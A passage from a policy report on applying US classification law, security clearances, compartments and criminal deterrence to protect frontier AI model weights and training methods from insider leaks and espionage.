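*United States v. Rosen* (2006) combined these rulings. The defendants were two pro-Israel lobbyists accused of passing on secrets that officials had told them in conversation. Judge T. S. Ellis III held that the law typically doesn't cover public information, but may cover the government's confirmation of it. The government later dropped the charges. Other courts don't have to follow the decision because it came from a trial court.

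### Who has to keep the secret

In *Rosen*, Ellis wrote that the information must be closely held *by the government*. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the Espionage Act to protect an AI company's files today, because the company, not the government, is guarding them. An engineer who took the company's weights could argue, as Heine did, that the government had never thought it necessary to withhold them, even if the company had guarded them very carefully.

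The argument might fail, because the phrase "closely held" comes from the courts and isn't in section 793, and a judge might accept a company's precautions as enough if, for example, the military already relied on the model. FAS's *Ruling Implies That Espionage Act Could Cover Unclassified Info* notes that in practice "closely held" has almost always meant classified government information. It also reports a warning, in a petition to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a ruling could open the way to new kinds of leak prosecutions. The boundary isn't completely settled, but a prosecutor wouldn't want a case to depend on it.

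Classification would fix most of this problem. A valid classification requires government ownership or control, and marking information as classified is itself a decision to withhold it. But classification can't make public information secret again. If a company had already released a model's weights or explained a training method at a conference, the government would struggle to show that it was closely holding that information.

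The rule from *Squillacote* could be important for algorithmic insights. Researchers publish many ideas for training models, most of which aren't very useful. Hearing that a leading lab tested a technique at enormous expense and found that it worked might therefore teach a rival much more than reading about the technique. If the test results were classified, confirming that the published technique works could count as disclosing defense information. It would no longer count once everyone in the field already believed the technique worked, because the confirmation would add nothing.

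### How a marking helps to prove the case

A classification marking doesn't automatically make something national defense information. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats the category as covering all classified information, but under *United States v. Rosen*, classification is neither strictly necessary for a conviction nor always sufficient. A jury still has to decide whether a particular document meets the test for national defense information. Judge Phillips, who agreed with the result in *Morison*, wrote that without this safeguard the Espionage Act would become "the simple Government Secrets Act which Congress has refused to enact".

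Still, the marking greatly helps prosecutors. Ellis called it "highly probative", for reasons that follow from the classification rules. Officials are only supposed to classify information about national security, so the marking is evidence that the subject matter qualifies. They also restrict access to a small number of people, which helps prove that the information is closely held, and they have to judge that disclosure could cause damage.

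The marking also shows who was "entitled to receive" the information, a phrase that section 793 does not define. In *Morison*, the appeals court held that the executive branch's rules supply the definition. Phillips thought classification was only evidence of potential damage, but conclusive proof of who was authorized to have the material.

Ellis also held that prosecutors must prove the defendants knew that the information was closely held and potentially harmful, and that the recipients weren't entitled to it. Someone who didn't know that the information was classified can't be guilty under this test. An engineer who has taken the government's training, signed its nondisclosure agreement and opened a file marked "Top Secret" will have a hard time claiming not to have known.

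At Linwei Ding's trial, his lawyers argued that too many Google employees could open the documents, that some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was in public patents. Proper markings and a short access list would mostly eliminate the first two arguments. The third would remain, because publication is as good a defense under *Heine* as in trade secret law.

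Judges also tend to defer to the government about whether a disclosure would be damaging. Mulligan and Elsea doubt that a defendant would succeed by simply asserting that the information was harmless. Judges could be especially deferential about AI, because few will feel qualified to say whether a change to a training algorithm matters to national security. A defendant would then struggle to show that the government had classified something trivial.

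### A weights file and a spoken recipe

Section 793 makes it easier to convict someone for handing over a file than for explaining what is in it. For objects such as documents, photographs, blueprints, instruments and notes, subsections (d) and (e) require prosecutors to prove that the defendant acted willfully. If the charge is that he communicated "information", they must also prove he had reason to believe it could be used to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. According to *Rosen*, Congress put "information" back into these provisions in 1950 and added this condition to make cases about intangible information harder to prove.

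A weights file should count as a document. The list also includes the word "model," though Congress presumably meant a physical one. A defense lawyer might argue that billions of numbers on a drive are intangible information, but the same argument would apply to any secret report saved as a PDF. A file also makes it easy to show what the defendant had, whether it was marked, and that he copied it.

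A training recipe that a researcher explains over dinner is information, so the additional condition applies. Courts disagree about what that condition means. Ellis thought prosecutors had to show a likelihood of bad faith, meaning a purpose to harm the United States or to aid a foreign government. A later opinion in the same case, summarized in Knight Institute's *District Ct. Op., United States v. Rosen et al* (2007), required the defendants to be aware that the information could be used to do either.

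Other judges have been less demanding. In the cases of Thomas Drake, who had worked at the National Security Agency, and the former CIA officer John Kiriakou, judges concluded that having "reason to believe" doesn't require intent to do harm. The judge in Kiriakou's case also thought that if a person has access to classified information, the government can largely infer his reason to believe from the classification.

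The difference between these readings matters a lot for AI because many of the most valuable secrets are insights that someone can explain in a few sentences, which are already hard to protect under trade secret law. If Ellis was right, they would be hard to protect under the Espionage Act too, since a researcher showing off to a friend at dinner doesn't want to hurt the United States. If the later judges were right, his security training and the "Secret" at the top of his memo could be enough to show the required intent, though prosecutors would still have to prove what he said.

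### How severe the penalties are

Here are the maximum prison terms, from lowest to highest, with the two trade secret crimes included for comparison.

| Offense | Who can commit it | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data without proof of intent or reason to believe it will cause harm (42 USC 2277) | Government employees and contractors | None, only a fine |
| Removing classified material (18 USC 1924) | Government employees, contractors and consultants | 5 years |
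| Disclosing, keeping or negligently losing defense information (18 USC 793) | Anyone who has it | 10 years |
| Disclosing codes or communications intelligence (18 USC 798) | Anyone | 10 years |
| Giving classified information to a foreign agent (50 USC 783) | Government employees, and the agent who receives it | 10 years |
| Disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe it will cause harm (42 USC 2274) | Anyone who has it | 10 years |
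| **Theft of trade secrets (18 USC 1832)** | Anyone | 10 years |
| **Economic espionage (18 USC 1831)** | Anyone | 15 years |
| Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to cause harm (42 USC 2274) | Anyone who has it | Life |
| Giving defense information to a foreign government (18 USC 794) | Anyone | Life, or death in limited cases |

The maximum sentence for an ordinary leak is ten years, the same as an engineer already faces for stealing trade secrets and less than the maximum for economic espionage. Outside the nuclear field, only section 794 carries penalties far above those in trade secret law, and it requires a foreign recipient. A reader could reasonably conclude from the table that classification would send more kinds of people to prison, but not for longer.

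The Espionage Act covers people who keep a file without planning to use it, people who lose one through gross negligence, and people who leak for reasons other than money. It also takes away the owner's power to give permission. Ding told Google that he only wanted a record of his work. If a jury believed an engineer who said that about trade secrets, it should acquit him, because he didn't intend anyone else to benefit. An engineer who said the same about classified files would be admitting that he kept them, which is an element of the offense under section 793(e).

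The second half looks much weaker in light of the US Sentencing Guidelines, which recommend a range of prison terms for each offender. Judges must consider that range but may sentence above or below it.

The recommended sentence for trade secret theft depends heavily on how much money the owner lost. Because a company still has its files after a thief copies them, the recommendation can be strangely low, such as Ding's range of zero to six months.

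For national defense information, the recommended sentencing range starts high regardless of financial loss. A first offender who discloses it faces a starting range of 51 to 63 months, or 87 to 108 months if the information was Top Secret. If the defendant had reason to believe that the disclosure would injure the United States or help a foreign nation, a tougher guideline raises those ranges to 97 to 121 months and, for Top Secret information, 168 to 210 months. That Top Secret range is well above the ten-year maximum for a single count, so a judge could reach it only by adding together sentences for several counts. Losing the information through gross negligence has a starting range of 12 to 18 months, or 27 to 33 months if it was Top Secret. A guilty plea usually lowers all of these ranges.

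The maximum sentences are the same, but the likely sentences can be very different. A classified version of Ding's case could have started at more than seven years instead of zero to six months. Because the Guidelines recommend longer sentences for Top Secret information, the official who chooses the classification level also indirectly chooses the recommended punishment.

Classification might not add much to the sentence for stealing a frontier model's weights. Courts can sometimes measure the loss from a stolen trade secret by what the owner spent on developing it. For a frontier model this could be hundreds of millions of dollars, which would push the recommended sentence up to the ten-year maximum or beyond if judges were willing to use that measure. Classification would still add a lot to the sentence for stealing something whose development cost nobody can estimate, such as an idea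 from a researcher who was working on several projects at once.

### One engineer under both sets of laws

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has authorized access to an unreleased model's weights and knows the unpublished method used to train it. He might mishandle these secrets in several ways.

#### He keeps the weights at home

Suppose an employee copies a model's weights to a drive as a souvenir because he is proud of the model. Trade secret law can punish copying alone, but only if he intends to benefit someone other than the company economically. He probably hasn't committed trade secret theft, unless prosecutors can find evidence of that intent, such as a job offer from a rival. The company can still fire him and sue to get the drive back.

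If the weights were classified, someone who willfully kept them on a drive could face up to ten years in prison under section 793(e). Prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that he had a buyer, and because the file is a document, they wouldn't need to prove that he had reason to believe it could harm the country. They could add a charge under section 1924 if he was working as a government contractor. If he had forgotten the drive was in his bag, he wouldn't have acted willfully, and they would have to prove gross negligence.

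#### He describes the method to a friend

Over a drink, an engineer tells a friend how his company trained its model. If the friend is starting a rival company and the engineer wants to help, this could be trade secret theft. The engineer might reply that he was only sharing his general experience, and without documents it would be hard to prove him wrong. If the friend is a schoolteacher who likes hearing about computers, there is no economic benefit, and the worst the engineer is likely to face is a lawsuit for breaking his nondisclosure agreement.

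If the method were classified, neither the schoolteacher nor the rival would be entitled to hear it. The engineer could face ten years in prison under section 793(d), though prosecutors would have to prove that he had reason to believe the information could be used to harm the United States or help a foreign nation. Whether he had bad intentions might decide the case if the judge followed Ellis, but hardly matter otherwise. The Espionage Act has no exception for an employee's general skill and experience, but he could still argue that what he described was common knowledge in the field and therefore not closely held.

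The friend probably commits no crime by listening, because the ban on receiving defense material in section 793(c) covers documents and other objects, not memories. Repeating the method could be a crime. The New York Sun's *Aipac Judge Throws Out First Amendment Claim* quotes Ellis's conclusion that the government can punish outsiders for receiving defense information without authorization and deliberately passing it on. Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that the friend knew he was breaking the law, because nobody had trained him in the classification rules.

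#### He posts the weights on principle

An engineer uploads an AI model's weights to a public website, with an essay about why no company should control them. The trade secret charge against him is weak because he may not have intended anyone to benefit economically.

Classification would make the biggest difference here. The weights are a document, he posted them deliberately, and in his essay he more or less admits that he knew he wasn't allowed to. His motive wouldn't protect him. In *Rosen*, Ellis wrote that a person who knowingly breaks the law by giving classified documents to the press could be convicted even if he saw it as an act of patriotism. According to Mulligan and Elsea, no court has acquitted a leaker on the ground that the public interest in the information justified the leak. Trade secret law's protection for whistleblowers wouldn't help either, because it doesn't apply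 to the Espionage Act.

He would probably raise the First Amendment. Mark and Scher think the amendment likely protects the algorithms behind a model but not the weights, so he might have a better argument if he had posted a paper explaining the training method. Even that argument could fail, because courts have accepted national security as a good enough reason to restrict what people with authorized access may say.

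It is less clear whether section 794, which carries a possible life sentence, would apply. The engineer could guess that foreign governments would download the weights, and the section covers indirect transmission. But the Supreme Court said in *Gorin* that the offense requires bad faith, and an engineer who wanted to give the model to everybody wasn't trying to give China an advantage. A prosecutor who already had a strong case under section 793 might not add the charge.

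Suppose the chief executive had read the essay, agreed with it and told him to go ahead. The trade secret case would fail, because the company had consented to the release of its own property. The Espionage Act case would remain, because a chief executive has no authority to decide who may receive classified information. Prosecutors could also charge both of them with conspiracy.

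## Security clearances and need-to-know rules

An engineer can post his company's model weights only if somebody has given him access to them. Criminal penalties apply after he posts them, but clearances and need-to-know rules may prevent him from getting that access.

### Getting a clearance

Suppose the government has classified a frontier lab's training methods as Top Secret, and a researcher who helped invent them needs a clearance to keep working on them. She became a US citizen ten years ago, and her parents live in Taiwan.

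An applicant for a security clearance needs a federal agency or an approved contractor as a sponsor, as USFCR's *Security Clearance Levels Explained* notes. The applicant then fills in Standard Form 86, a questionnaire of more than 100 pages that covers where they have lived, worked and studied, their relatives, foreign contacts and travel, debts, any drug use, police record and parts of their mental health history. Lying on the form is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. An ordinary company would take a legal risk under employment law by asking some of these questions.

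The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95 percent of the executive branch's background investigations, according to the *Security Clearance Guide 2026*. Its investigators check an applicant's answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and acquaintances such as colleagues and neighbors. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.

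Officials called adjudicators then decide her case under thirteen guidelines. The Director of National Intelligence signed the guidelines in December 2016, and they took effect in June 2017. They cover allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behavior, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, past handling of protected information, outside activities and misuse of computers. Adjudicators consider her whole life, so an old debt that she has paid off may not matter. But they must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security, while a criminal defendant gets the benefit of reasonable doubt.

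Her parents come under "foreign influence", because a foreign government might pressure her through them. That doesn't automatically rule her out. Adjudicators consider how close she is to her parents and which government might be interested in them. Parents in Beijing would make her case much harder.

Investigations under the guidelines are probably better at finding debts and foreign ties than at identifying someone who will decide five years later that the public should have the model weights. Still, companies rarely examine job candidates' lives this closely, and such an investigation might well expose a candidate who already works for a foreign intelligence service or an impostor applying for a remote job.

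### How long it takes

A Top Secret clearance for a contractor employee now takes an average of 243 days, and a Secret clearance takes 197, according to the latest figures reported by ClearanceJobs, a trade site. The Top Secret average includes 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to decide whether to grant the clearance.

Other official figures look better because they measure different things. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives averages of 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret in the last quarter of 2025, but these leave out the slowest tenth of cases. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* reports official government-wide times of 205 and 92 days for the same quarter. Such averages include many military recruits (ClearanceJobs, *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process*, 2026), so they are of little use to an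 AI company. The Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* reports the fastest investigations in over a decade, at 57 days for Top Secret, but that figure covers only the investigation stage and also leaves out the slowest tenth of cases.

The trend in clearance times is unclear because DCSA recently switched from reporting only its fastest cases to reporting all of them. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that average times for initial Top Secret clearances rose between 2022 and 2025, and that agencies missed their goals for nearly every phase of the process.

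The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80 percent of workers start on a preliminary determination, based on partial checks, before their vetting is finished. The estimate uses incomplete data and includes jobs with no access to secrets. Contractors can also get interim clearances, though the most sensitive programs usually require a final one.

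Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If that pace has held, a researcher who waited eight months for a clearance could find that her method now needs twice as much computing power as competing methods to perform equally well.

If the government classified an AI researcher's methods and applied the rules strictly, she would have to stop using techniques she invented until an official approved her access to them. The government would presumably make some temporary arrangement for existing staff, but it would then be relying on people it hadn't yet vetted when the secret was newest.

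### Keeping a clearance and losing it

A researcher signs Standard Form 312, the government's nondisclosure agreement, before she sees anything classified. It binds her for life unless the government releases her in writing. She agrees that the government can ask a court to stop her from disclosing classified information, and she signs over to the government any money she makes from disclosing it. Her employer can't waive these terms.

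The government used to reinvestigate people with a Top Secret clearance about every five years. It now uses "continuous vetting", which automatically searches criminal, financial and other records for signs of trouble. Clearance holders must also report certain things themselves, including foreign travel and close contacts with foreigners. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs.

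An automatic search is useful only if somebody follows up on the alerts it produces. According to Performance Accountability Council figures, the number of alerts awaiting further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. Company representatives complained to DCSA that some employees with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions. These employees could also be delayed in moving to a new program, even if they had done nothing wrong.

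A person loses access when her job no longer requires it, even if she has done nothing wrong. The government can also suspend or revoke her clearance. A contractor's employee can usually see the reasons and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court said that nobody has a right to a clearance. Courts rarely question the government's judgment about whom to trust.

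Classification would add a non-criminal punishment, the loss of a security clearance. Adjudicators can revoke a researcher's clearance if they have doubts about her, without the proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a jury would need to convict her of leaking. A company can already fire her on suspicion, but she can then go to a rival. If most frontier AI work were classified, losing her clearance would shut her out of the whole field. Many researchers might find this threat more believable than prison because the government can carry it out so easily.

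A president can also abuse the clearance system. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had disputed Trump's claims about the 2020 election. He also ordered the suspension of clearances held by people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. An AI lab whose researchers all needed clearances would have good reason to avoid annoying the president.

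### Researchers who aren't citizens

Only US citizens can get a full security clearance, which excludes green card holders. Naturalized citizens are eligible, as are many dual citizens.

Executive Order 12968, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1995, makes a narrow exception for foreigners with special expertise. An agency needs a compelling reason to use it. Investigators must be able to check the past ten years of the person's life, and access is limited to specific projects and to information the United States would be willing to share with the person's home country. Under the rules for contractors, this "limited access authorization" goes no higher than Secret.

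A Canadian researcher might therefore be allowed to work on a Secret project, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly wouldn't, because the United States wouldn't release the information to China. Neither could work on a Top Secret project.

This would hurt American AI labs badly. The think tank MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), based on papers accepted by a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 38 percent of the top researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. These figures are several years old and include university researchers, but more recent hiring shows a similar pattern. In 2025 The New York Times reported that the first eleven researchers Meta announced for its Superintelligence Labs were all immigrants, and that seven were born in China.

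Labs don't routinely publish their researchers' citizenship, so any estimate of how many would be excluded from classified work has to be rough. In a lab with 1,000 researchers and the same mix as MacroPolo's sample, about 630 would have taken their first degree abroad. If half of those have since become US citizens, the lab would lose about 315 people from its classified work. If only a quarter have, it would lose about 470. So roughly 30 to 50 percent of the lab's researchers would have to leave the project or move to unclassified work.

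The remaining 530 to 685 would need clearances. If they all applied at once, waited the current average of 243 days and couldn't do classified work in the meantime, the lab would lose another 350 to 450 years of research time. Interim clearances would reduce this loss a lot, but so many applications at once could increase it.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that tries to close every avenue of espionage could lose its multinational talent. That loss could also undermine the secrecy the state is trying to protect. A Chinese researcher who is locked out of his own project still remembers how the training method works, and labs in Beijing would want to hire him. If he joined one, he would be helping a rival find the next insight, even if his former colleagues protected it better.

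The citizenship rule would disrupt a lab much less if the government classified only a finished model's weights than if it also classified algorithmic insights. Only a small number of engineers need direct access to the weights, and a lab could probably find enough citizens for that work. Most of the research staff use algorithmic insights every day, so the rule would affect many more people.

### What the company has to pass

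To hold classified information, a lab needs a facility clearance for the company under Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, even if its employees already have clearances. Companies, like individuals, can't apply for a clearance on their own. A government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance must sponsor the company for work that requires access to classified information.

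The company has to be organized under US law and sign a security agreement with the government. Its chief executive and certain other senior managers need clearances. It must appoint a facility security officer, run a program to detect insider threats, train its staff, report suspicious contacts and submit to government inspections. Google DeepMind would have a particularly hard time, because its headquarters are in London and it would need an arrangement between the US and British governments to share classified work with its staff there.

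Officials also review the company for foreign ownership, control or influence. The company has to disclose foreign shareholders who own 5 percent or more of it, foreign directors, foreign debts and substantial foreign income. Frontier labs would have a lot to disclose. The Japanese group SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders, and Anthropic has raised money from the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar.

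A company with foreign investors can still get a security clearance. If the investors own a minority stake and can't appoint a director, the board may only have to pass a resolution denying them access to classified information. If a foreign owner controls the company, officials can require that owner to transfer its voting rights to American citizens who hold clearances.

Smaller organizations may be able to avoid some of the expense. According to the NISPPAC report of a March 2026 meeting between government and industry, small contractors and universities can do Secret and Top Secret work on a service provider's systems without building their own facilities. That wouldn't help much with training a frontier model, which takes a very large data center.

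Inspections are the part that a company can't easily copy. A lab that sets its own security rules can relax them when it falls behind a competitor, but if it neglected the government's rules, it could lose its facility clearance, and with it the right to work on its own classified technology.

### Need-to-know in practice

The *Security Clearance Guide 2026* puts the number of people with clearances at 3.7 million, including about 1.26 million at Top Secret. A secret that all of them could read wouldn't stay secret for long, so most of the protection has to come from the need-to-know rule.

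Under the need-to-know rule, anyone holding classified information must check that a recipient needs it for their work before sharing it. Seniority doesn't count, so even a senior scientist with a Top Secret clearance may be told nothing about a neighboring project. For especially sensitive information, the government sets up a compartment with its own codeword and list of members. A new member gets a briefing and signs another agreement before seeing any of the information. When a member leaves the project, an official takes them off the list and reminds them of their obligations.

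Intelligence compartments also require special rooms, and people must leave their phones outside. This rule would have hindered the engineers accused of photographing hundreds of screens at Google and another company. Strict access lists might also have limited how much Linwei Ding could copy from Google.

Membership lists take work to maintain. At the March meeting, industry's representative complained that military departments had failed for over a year to fix an inefficient system for nominating people to intelligence compartments, according to NISPPAC. After a researcher receives her clearance, a lab could face a second wait for her access to a compartment.

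### RAND's five security levels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the most detailed account of how compartments might work at an AI company. They consulted 20 experts, ten at a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely, and interviewed eight people at greater length. The experts rated how feasible each method of stealing algorithmic insights would be for attackers of different strengths, and how well various defenses would work. The researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find levels of defense that were too weak or too strong. They also drew on published research and past cases of espionage.

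They identified 44 methods of attack, 38 of which came from RAND's 2024 study of model weights. The six new ones are:

- hiring or questioning former employees;
- drawing secrets out of people in friendly conversation;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- planting cameras or microphones inside it;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- poisoning an AI model's training data so that it later leaks secrets.

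A microphone behind a television will never record a model's weights, but it could easily record someone explaining how to train one.

The experts consistently named human intelligence (getting secrets from people by bribery, blackmail, seduction or conversation) as the highest-priority threat. They rated it and other non-cyber risks highly feasible for every class of attacker. They were especially worried about employees who say too much at conferences and parties without realizing it.

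Some computer attacks, such as tampering with the open-source software that AI developers rely on, also scored highly at every level. Several of the easiest methods involve both human and cyber threats, as when a hacker finds a password that someone left exposed. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix covers compartments instead, so it is hard to say how large the gap between human and cyber threats was.

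The study then sets out five levels of security, each meant to stop a stronger attacker:

| Level | Attacker | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring of computers and networks |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know, security training, exit procedures for departing staff |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal compartments with codewords and access lists, background screening, no personal devices |
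| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million, backed by a state | Separate encryption keys for each compartment, two-person access, travel limits, shielded rooms |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion, backed by a leading state | Staff with clearances, one compartment per person, no remote work, possibly on-site housing |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalization the central principle for protecting insights. In their example, an imaginary Dr. Chen works on training data and wants to know how it affects a colleague's secret training recipe. With no compartments, the colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 3, the summary goes through a monitored channel and the system flags it as unusual. At level 5, Dr. Chen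 doesn't know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through an administrator, two researchers write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and someone carries it over on a storage device under a two-person rule.

By level 5, a spy who recruited Dr. Chen would get only a summary of how data affects the recipe. To steal the recipe itself, the spy would have to recruit someone in the other compartment.

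AI systems can undermine this arrangement. A coding assistant that searches the company's entire codebase may show a researcher techniques from a compartment he isn't allowed to enter. Level 4 in the study would ban assistants that run on an outside vendor's servers, but an internal assistant would still need separate access rules for every compartment.

Companies can reach levels 1 to 3 without government help, and the study notes that security-conscious defense contractors already meet similar requirements. To reach levels 4 and 5, companies might need help from the national security community, particularly with vetting staff and building secure facilities.

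Clearances appear only at level 5, while need-to-know begins at level 2. This is evidence against treating classification as a single package, since a company can start using need-to-know, the most important part, long before it needs the government to investigate anyone. Level 5 offers better protection against planted spies, though the authors describe clearances as an imperfect defense even against them.

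The study's biggest weakness is that it relies on opinions and doesn't test whether labs at a higher level lose fewer secrets. Its table of participants also lists only one expert in AI research, against eight in security engineering and security leadership. The participants disagreed strongly about measures that would slow research, but few of them were researchers who would have to work under those measures.

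### What happens when colleagues can't talk

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Tens of thousands of people helped make material for the atomic bomb without knowing what the material was for. The project still produced a bomb in about three years, so restricting knowledge this way doesn't make a major scientific project impossible.

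Need-to-know rules slowed some of the work on the atomic bomb, by the physicist Richard Feynman's account. In *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* (1985), he describes a group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Nobody had told them what the numbers meant, and they solved three problems in nine months. After J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them, they invented better methods, worked at night, and solved nine problems in three months, nine times their earlier rate. Feynman was telling a good story decades later, and the group might have improved with practice anyway, but it seems plausible that people work better when they know what their work is for.

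Feynman also recalls that workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing uranium unsafely, because those who understood the danger hadn't been allowed to explain it. He had to go there and tell them how to avoid an accident.

Oppenheimer persuaded Groves to let the scientists inside Los Alamos talk fairly freely, and they held regular meetings about the whole project. This openness let colleagues help each other, while the fence around the site kept secrets from the outside world. But it also let one disloyal physicist, Klaus Fuchs, learn a great deal to pass on to the Soviet Union.

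Joseph and Poznansky (2024) argue in *Secret Innovation* that secrecy inside an organization can sometimes help research. They point out that secretive agencies have produced radical inventions, and offer a mathematical model to explain why. They still accept the usual view that people innovate more when they share ideas.

In the model, a researcher wants to test a risky idea, and a manager decides whether to approve the test. If a step causes a scandal or wastes money, whoever authorized it bears the full political cost, and the other person bears only a fraction *x* of it. Testing costs *k*, putting the idea into use costs *c*, and a successful test promises a benefit of *b*. The manager will approve an open test only if the chance of success is at least *k*/(*b* − *c*). The researcher will run a secret test if the chance is above *k*/(*b* − *xc*), because the manager will later authorize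 putting the idea into use, leaving the researcher to bear only *xc* of that cost.

For example, let *k* be 2, *c* be 6, *b* be 10 and *x* be one half. The manager requires at least a 50 percent chance of success, while the researcher requires only 29 percent. Although they want the same thing, an idea with a 40 percent chance will be tested only if the researcher can keep it secret.

Their best example is CORONA, the first American spy satellite. The Air Force classified an earlier version of the project, but Air Force leaders knew all about the research. The Air Force secretary was reluctant to fund the work and wouldn't let anyone build even a mockup without his approval. The project's supporters then planned to cancel it publicly and restart it in secret under the CIA. At about the same time, the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 changed officials' minds about satellites,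 so it's hard to know how much secrecy helped.

The other main example is MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to learn mind control, in which researchers gave LSD to people without their knowledge. The agency's director avoided learning the details. As the model predicts, secrecy protected this disgraceful research from managers who would have stopped it.

Joseph and Poznansky study secrecy between researchers and their bosses, so their work doesn't address the concern about researchers being unable to talk to each other. Their model is also a better fit for a government agency that fears scandal than for an AI company whose investors expect it to take risks. A small secret team might be bolder than a large open one, but its members would still need to share their results with each other.

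The evidence for keeping outsiders away from a research group's work is much stronger than the evidence for limiting what its members can share with each other. Repetitive work, such as running a data center, can probably continue under such limits with little harm. Research is harder to divide because nobody knows in advance which two ideas belong together. Dr. Chen might have noticed a mistake in the training recipe if she had seen all of it, and a summary written by the people who made the mistake is unlikely to help her find it.

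## Whether the penalties deter insiders

Criminal penalties protect secrets mainly by deterring leaks. Sending an engineer to prison doesn't get his company's model weights back from a public website, and the company could prevent him from leaking anything else by cutting off his access. The case for punishing AI leakers more heavily therefore depends on whether people tempted to leak consider the punishment and hold back.

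### The expected penalty

The simplest model of deterrence multiplies two numbers. If *p* is the chance of punishment and *S* is the length of the sentence, the expected penalty is

*E* = *p* × *S*

If a law sent 5 percent of leakers to prison for 120 months each, the expected penalty would be 6 months. If another law sent half of them to prison for 24 months each, the expected penalty would be 12 months. An insider who calculates the expected penalty should find the second law twice as frightening, despite its much shorter sentence.

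Evidence on ordinary crime suggests that this formula is wrong to treat doubling the sentence and doubling the chance of punishment as equal deterrents. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the certainty of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and that making a long sentence longer achieves little or nothing. The National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), which summarizes a 2013 essay by Nagin, calls certainty "vastly more powerful". Even draconian punishments don't work if criminals see only a slim chance of getting caught, according to another of the institute's summaries.

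Nagin relies on a few studies he considers convincing. California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of similar people with only one such conviction, but this deterrent effect is probably not worth the cost of so much imprisonment. In Richmond, Virginia, much harsher sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. Teenagers in Florida hardly changed their behavior when they turned 18 and faced adult penalties. But in one experiment, the immediate threat of even a short time in jail got many people who owed court fines to pay them.

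These results suggest that the first few months of a sentence deter people much more than the last few years. Classifying AI should therefore have the most effect on people who may face no prison today, such as those who leak on principle, because a sentence of even two or three years would be a big change for them.

Nagin also explains why certainty might matter more. Someone who gets arrested can lose his job, his friends and his reputation, however long the sentence turns out to be. To include these losses in the formula, let *a* be the chance of arrest, *c* the chance that an arrest leads to prison, and *L* the other losses, measured in the months of prison that would feel equally bad. Then

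*E* = *a* × (*L* + *c* × *S*)

Suppose *a* is 5 percent, *L* is 60 months, *c* is one half and *S* is 120 months. The expected penalty is then 6 months. Doubling the sentence raises it to 9 months, while doubling the chance of arrest raises it to 12, because arrest brings other losses besides the risk of prison. Classification would also increase *L*, since a researcher who lost her clearance could be shut out of her field.

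An AI engineer probably has a large salary and a good reputation to lose, and he may spend weeks planning what to do, so he might give more weight than a Florida teenager to the difference between one year in prison and ten. Nobody has run a comparable study on spies, and one would be difficult because there are so few of them. Still, highly paid people with a lot to lose seem unlikely to care less about getting caught than other people do.

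### How often leakers go to prison

An agency that suspects someone has leaked its classified information to the press can send the Justice Department a "crimes report", or referral. Agencies sent 183 of these between 2005 and 2009, according to Dark Reading's *FBI Finds Suspects In Half Of Leak Cases*. The FBI opened 26 investigations and identified 14 suspects, FAS reports. Prosecutors had charged none of the suspects when the FBI gave Congress these figures in April 2010.

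The government then pursued leaks much more aggressively under President Obama. Agencies sent an average of 39 referrals a year, according to FAS (2019), or about 315 over his eight years in office. The Washington Times (2017) counts at least eight prosecutions in that period, more than under all previous presidents combined. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the Defense Department's personnel security research center, puts the number at roughly a dozen. By these counts, between 2.5 and 4 percent of referrals led to prosecution. Even if every prosecution had ended in a ten-year sentence, the expected penalty for a referred leak would have been only three to five months.

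This rough estimate may be too low, because one person can cause several referrals and some referrals are weak. The risk also grows with repeated leaks. If each leak carries an independent 2.5 percent chance of prosecution, a person who leaks ten times has a 22 percent chance of facing charges. But the estimate may also be too high, because agencies don't notice or report every leak.

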